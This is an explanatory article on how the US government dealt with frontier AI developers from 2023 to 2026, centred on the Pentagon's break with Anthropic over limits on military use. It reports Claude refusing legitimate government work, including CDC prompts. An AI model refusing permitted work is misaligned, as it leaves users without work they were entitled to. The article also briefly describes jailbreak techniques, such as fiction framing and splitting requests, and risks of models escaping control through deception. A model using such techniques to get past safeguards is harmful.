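# Governments and frontier AI developers: how AI became a national security matter

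## How governments and AI developers dealt with each other before 2026

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell access to their models to the public, businesses and governments. Until 2026 the US government mostly dealt with these companies by asking for pledges, test results and early access to new models. The main exception was a requirement to report on large models, which President Biden ordered in October 2023 and President Trump repealed in January 2025. Officials took stronger measures in 2026, when the Defense Department broke with Anthropic over limits on military use and the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Axios reported in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) that those controls led to the takedown of two of Anthropic's models.

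### One model, many uses

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as reasoning and science. A defence ministry could once buy a program for sorting satellite images from a company that might not matter to hospitals or banks. A frontier model, however, learns from a very broad body of text and code, and the same skill can be used in many settings. A model that can find the bug crashing a company's payroll system can probably also look for one that would let an intruder in. Similarly, a model that can explain a laboratory method to a biology student may explain it to someone who wants to grow a pathogen.

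Biden's officials expected this to affect government agencies too. Jobs that had each needed their own software might in future rely on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". The officials also observed that the shift had happened mostly outside government, and that much of the computing power and expertise was in the private sector. The state therefore relies on others to make a technology that it both wants and worries about.

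President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

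Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into pieces that each look harmless. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them, so a report that someone has "jailbroken" a model means little until the reader knows which kind they found.

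Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to requests. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can often train it to stop refusing requests. Some developers publish their weights. If a developer keeps them secret, a thief who copies the file gets most of what the developer paid for in the training run.

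Pre-release testing means having a government body or an outside party examine a model before the public can use it. Much of it is red-teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it. Testers may also want a version without the developer's safeguards, because a refusal from the finished product shows only that the safeguards held against that tester, and the model may still have the knowledge they are testing for. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge both in the form it received them and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more ability.

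### What a government can do to a developer

A government that wants something from a developer has five main instruments.

- It can buy, or refuse to buy. A large customer can write conditions into the contract, and so can a supplier whose product the customer badly wants.
- It can exclude a supplier. With a supply chain risk designation, a US agency formally finds that a company's products pose a security risk and keeps them out of sensitive systems.
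- It can control exports. A seller then needs a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons.
- It can compel production under the Defense Production Act, which the law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described as a Korean War-era law that lets the president speed up deliveries. Trump used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and raise output of critical supplies, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023).
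- It can ask informally. A phone call from the White House has no legal force, although a company that hopes for contracts or licences has reasons to take it seriously.

A developer can decline a government contract or request, but it can contest an exclusion, an export control or an order under the Defense Production Act only by persuading the agency or going to court.

### 2023: pledges, then a duty to report

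The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments, announced on 21 July 2023, from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights that the pledges explicitly targeted frontier models. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team major new models, in-house and with outside experts, for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for any capacity to copy themselves. They also promised to work towards sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They would protect unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and publish reports on new models' capabilities and limitations.

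None of the pledges were binding. In July, those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second round in September, instead measured each company against its own most advanced model, so the pledges had some effect on firms behind the leaders. In both rounds, the companies intended their pledges to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre called the July pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

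A binding rule of a limited kind followed on 30 October 2023. In Executive Order 14110 Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, to report three things on an ongoing basis:

1. what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
2. who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
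3. how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

The reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department could later replace this definition with its own. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters and their locations.

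This part of the order only required companies to report information. It did not let the Commerce Department stop them from training or releasing a model. Even so, Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as the legal basis drew criticism. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, observed that concerns such as discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while the authority for its testing and reporting rules came from a Cold War law about national defence. Roll Call, however, noted that presidents had routinely used the act to oversee companies for national security purposes. The reporting duty also stayed fairly close to security. Before official test guidance existed, companies had to report results on bioweapons, software exploits and self-replication, among other things. Still, requiring test results is quite different from using the act to speed up mask deliveries.

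Biden used a different law to deal with foreign customers. Under the president's emergency economic powers, he told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. National security law was already starting to cover the training of AI models, though this measure was aimed at foreign customers.

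### 2024: testing by agreement

To carry out the scientific side of this policy, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The companies got free expert testing and had not promised to hold back a model that did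 badly.

Biden built on this arrangement in the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25. He made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing and told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before release within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests were to cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other such models. For classified work, the National Security Agency was to develop rapid tests of offensive cyber ability within 120 days, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do.

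The memorandum bound the agencies. It asked developers to cooperate and gave the institute no means of making them.

Much of NSM-25 concerned the government as a customer. The White House wanted to simplify purchasing so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, and it wanted agencies to share general-purpose systems where the law allowed. It treated model weights as a target for foreign spies and told agencies to help protect the industry from espionage. It also called for a companion framework that would list prohibited uses of AI in national security work and set minimum precautions for "high impact" ones. Executive branch policy therefore set some of the limits on how soldiers and intelligence officers could use a model, and any later president could rewrite that policy without asking Congress or the suppliers.

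### 2025: repeal, a new name and a plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 actions listed for revocation in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the presidential directive behind the reporting duty. Three days later, the White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which opens by calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan, in a passage reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes similarities between some of the tasks in Biden's order and the order on AI that Trump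 signed in June 2026.

Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days, but he did not replace NSM-25 until June 2026. Its instructions to seek voluntary tests of frontier models therefore remained formally in place throughout 2025, even though Trump had repealed the order they came from. When he replaced the memorandum, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused it of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and of leaving the military dependent on single vendors.

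The testing body survived as well. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that commercial AI would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025) found the two promises somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

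On testing, MacKenzie is closer to right. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, which is close to the job Biden had given its predecessor. It stayed inside NIST. The list of risks shrank, at least on paper. The statement named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks", while the 2024 memorandum had also named models acting autonomously and effects on civil rights. CAISI also received work more concerned with international competition: checking foreign AI systems for backdoors and covert influence, and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

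The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised its premise as American dominance in AI being a foundation of national security. The plan criticised Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and left the choice between open and closed models fundamentally to the developer (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archive copy). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to partner with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks. The plan itself placed no duty on developers. It consists largely of recommended actions for agencies, and Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, judged that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

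The White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended that agencies contract only with makers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an executive order against federal use of biased models the same month. A company could ignore this and keep selling to everyone else, but an administration that disliked regulating AI had found that it could set terms for the models it bought. On exports, the administration focused on hardware. The plan's two headings that mention export controls concern computing power and chipmaking equipment.

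By the end of 2025, the federal government had dropped the federal reporting duty and had not replaced it with a requirement to submit models for testing. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the companies as having had "a relatively free hand" in this period. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the government models to test before release since 2024. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that many of the other leading developers agreed to do so only in May 2026. Meanwhile, the government was buying more AI. The Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and the action plan called for agencies to give a frontier language model, as far as practicable, to every federal employee whose work could benefit from one.

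## What governments buy from frontier developers, and what each side depends on

On 14 July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The four companies may have received much less than the combined maximum of $800 million. The contracts were for "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of steps for a user as well as answering questions. Later that year, Trump renamed the department the Department of War by executive order, though only Congress can change its legal name.

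### Claude Gov and its clearances

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the department. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

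Claude Gov has lighter safeguards than the commercial version of Claude. A monitor gives users' prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with the model, was also looser. As of January 2026 it let defence users analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see how the department used the model.

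The difference between the versions affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

To support classified projects, Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified information, known as FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. Impact Levels 6 and 7 are higher. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data". Any company hoping to take Anthropic's place would need similar approvals,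 which only the government can grant, and getting them can take a long time.

### The contract records

The documents behind the July 2025 agreements became public in September 2026, after The Intercept, an investigative news outlet, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. All four also accepted a clause under which data is shared in both directions.

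This is closer to joint engineering than to buying finished software. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The purposes stated in the contracts are broad enough to include targeting, but a purpose written into a prototype contract is weak evidence that anyone has used the resulting system for that purpose.

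The companies also had to give the department "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to Biddle's article, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group. The stated reason was that developers can see the next wave of models clearly and could help the department avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. Her concern is reasonable, since a supplier has little reason to alarm its customer. But a developer knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders do not, so the department would probably want both the developer's forecasts and independent tests.

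The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the department proposed this wording in a draft, the company rejected it, and the signed agreement does not contain it. The department's spokesman said the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI.

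The government's handling of the records makes this hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final documents. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually called it "not the final version". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number. In OpenAI's later agreement for classified networks, the government blacked out the entire matching section.

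Even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that rarely refuses. It's easy to see why, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

### GenAI.mil and the suppliers after Anthropic

Most defence staff use these models for more ordinary work. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Talks about adding Claude became the dispute over contract terms that ended with the department designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026, nearly nine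 months after the launch.

The department says the military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, which involve a lot of documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

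The War Department announced a new group of suppliers for classified work on 1 May 2026. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will put their technology on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The department added Oracle after announcing the other seven.

| Company | July 2025 agreement | Classified networks, May 2026 | GenAI.mil, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
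| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Oracle | No | Yes | No |
| Reflection | No | Yes | No |

The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which makes its choice of models look wider than it is. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle are better known for cloud computing and chips than for frontier models. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July. The other three, Google, OpenAI and xAI, already had agreements in 2025.

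Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the full terms from Hegseth and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies and whether he had offered any of them language he had not offered Anthropic. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the department treated Anthropic's rivals alike.

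### Laboratories and civil agencies

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Livermore offered Claude to its roughly 10,000 staff later that year. A supplier can't simply switch off a model that a laboratory runs on its own machine, as it could a model on the supplier's servers, but the laboratory still needs the developer for the next version.

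Trump put this kind of work under one programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models in a single platform, and to use that platform to train new scientific models and automate research. In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Besides fees, the developers stand to gain access to the scientific data and expert users at the department's laboratories, which are hard to find elsewhere.

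For civil agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, negotiated deals that any agency could use. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to executive branch agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the $1 price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These prices were far below cost, presumably because the companies hoped agencies would renew at a normal price once their staff had got used to the tools.

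In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order therefore covered the laboratories and civil agencies too, although the dispute was about military use.

### What developers need from the government

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told a court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Anthropic had reason to put the figure high because it was asking for urgent relief. If the figure is even roughly right, most of the potential loss is outside the contract, in sales to businesses that also deal with the government.

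For example, the design software company Figma had built the AI features of its products for federal agencies on Claude. In May 2026 it told investors that Anthropic's supply chain risk label could harm its ability to sell to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A customer in this position has a reason to build on another model next time, whatever the courts decide.

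Suppliers are exposed as well. In a February post, Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Nvidia sells to both the military and Anthropic, which runs on its chips. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's words, taken literally, would have forced Nvidia to stop doing business with Anthropic, but that the formal designation might be much narrower than his post. In August the district court found that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a boycott.

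The government also has influence over power and building sites. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres and new power generation. Developers already build on private land, so offering federal sites gives officials less leverage than a threat to chip supply would.

Anthropic told investors about its exposure to government actions in the prospectus for its public offering. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report written before the document was public, quotes its warning that the February actions could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions". The company also cited the June 2026 export restrictions and said that similar measures could return. Selling to agencies carried the further risk that the government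 might change its view of Anthropic or its technology.

In the full filing, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

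Anthropic also warned investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company saw a risk of worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It still expected to continue its political advocacy.

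Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of this list is weak evidence. The export restrictions and the supply chain designation deserve more weight because both had already happened.

### Are the models essential?

The War Department said in its May announcement that American leadership in AI is "indispensable to national security", a claim about the whole industry. There is at least some evidence on the narrower question of whether the department's own work now depends on frontier models.

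GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million by mid-June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Two weeks later, it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which would be up to two thirds of the people it was built for.

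Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, but the department's May figure of 1.3 million counted everyone who had used the platform at all. Those people had written "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, or roughly 15 to 75 each. Many had joined partway through, and some probably use it all day, but the typical user in the spring still seems to have been trying out the tool more than relying on it.

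Some use is also compulsory. One official said that staff who hadn't run a product through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

There is much less evidence of savings. The department says that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days", but it did not name the tasks or give any measurements in its announcement. Warren likewise criticized the department for offering only the quantity of use as proof of success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the models are useful and that the government's version of them is not yet very good. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an inbox, though the department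 counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform.

The strongest example of dependence is probably the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and the military uses for command and control and for combining intelligence. Its use surged in 2026, after Defense Department leaders ordered it made a formal long-term programme. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the department would not confirm who runs Maven. The office in charge, formerly the CDAO, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office under a September order requiring agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and its website now names only two officials.

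The break with Anthropic tested how hard it is to change supplier. Trump and Hegseth gave their orders at the end of February. By mid-June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, put the figure at about 90% for classified systems and expected to finish by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched "months ago".

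So replacing one supplier took more than six months, even with the president and the defence secretary pushing for it. Michael called the change "great" and said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he is defending his own decision, and gave no figures for the cost of the move or any work it disrupted. He admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model". He must have meant on classified systems, since Gemini had been on GenAI.mil from the start.

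If Michael's account is right, Claude was hard to replace quickly but not essential. The department replaced it with other frontier models, so the episode doesn't show whether the department could manage without any. Michael's account would also mean that the government's bargaining position depends on having at least two or three developers with comparable models and the necessary clearances. With only one, a threat to exclude that developer would be much less credible.

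## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over limits on military use

The dispute began with the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 defence officials told Anthropic that it would first have to remove all its usage restrictions. They wanted to replace these with an "all lawful uses" clause, which would have let the military and the department's contractors and subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Much of what is public about these talks comes from the emails and declarations that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on in its August 2026 ruling.

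Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, that had always been in its terms with the department. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

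Michael remembered one meeting as more alarming. He told the court that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions, while the district court saw it as an offer to make the limits more flexible. It was probably both, because a rule with exceptions is looser than a flat ban, but a commander who needed an exception during an operation would have had to wait for Anthropic to respond.

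### The January memorandum

In a strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, Hegseth made this negotiating position a rule for every supplier. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the department buys AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

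The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (models that do not quite behave as intended), while Amodei was arguing nearly the opposite about autonomous weapons.

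According to Defense One (2026), the new clause required uses of AI to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Earlier "responsible AI" policy had set a higher standard specifically for AI.

The court record shows that the Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing about the two limits since the autumn, so the dispute did not begin with reports that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, starts its account with those reports and places both Hegseth's memorandum and Anthropic's request for limits after them.

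The use of Claude in an operation made the dispute worse. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned that use while talking to a software vendor. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the break that the company had no objection to it.

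### What the usage policy could do

If an officer had asked Claude Gov to sort through the location records of a million Americans, the request would have violated the usage policy, but the policy was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If the company had learned of the request later, it could have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but it could not have switched off the version in use.

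Anthropic told the district court in detail that a model does not change once it is on the department's systems, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic said, it has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it for real work. The government did not rebut this account.

In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's lawyers later dropped this argument and said instead that a future version might contain changes that testers would find hard to detect.

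Claude's training gives the government a better argument than the usage policy does. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sided with the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its opinion stresses that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Such a refusal can come without warning, and the user may not be able to argue with it.

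Deleting the two limits from the contract would not have changed how Anthropic trained Claude. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also came from the commercial version. "Any lawful use" language would therefore have settled who formally decided how Claude could be used, but the department would still have had much the same model.

### The deadline

By early 2026 both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for hard limits on democracies' use of AI against their own people, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

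The two men met on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on which the district court relied, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

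Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He said the department was entitled to choose another supplier and that Anthropic would help with the change. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that the company was not withdrawing from the talks.

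At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk, announced the ban on contractors doing business with it, and called the decision final.

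The written case came afterwards. Michael's memo, four pages long, is dated three days after the posts. It describes how a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, and gives four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law;
- it wanted an approval role in operations;
- it had been "increasingly hostile" in the press;
- it had questioned the use of its technology during an operation.

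Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received his letter the next day and had 30 days to appeal. He had also made a determination under a second procurement law. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive this document, also dated 3 March, until 19 March. The company had known about the threat for three days before the posts, but it had no chance to answer the factual case before Hegseth acted on it. Two courts considered whether these actions were legal, and they disagreed.

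Negotiations continued nonetheless. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei accused the department and OpenAI of lying about the deal they had just made. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. He also read Hegseth's letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a department contract, which is far narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post.

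Also on 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The prohibition was to be written into all current and future contracts with defence companies. In the meantime, the military kept using Claude. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban.

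### The civil agencies

Other agencies began to comply that Friday evening or over the weekend. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, a service it offers to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told, on the president's authority, to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

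The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed in the next few days. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. On 2 March, after the ban had been announced, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

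Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the president's direction as his reason. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that the statute behind Hegseth's letter covers only defence procurement, so the civil agencies were acting on a social media post. But Anthropic conceded in court that it had no evidence of action by the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts or the Executive Office of the President.

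### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Biden had used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which is much stronger. Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

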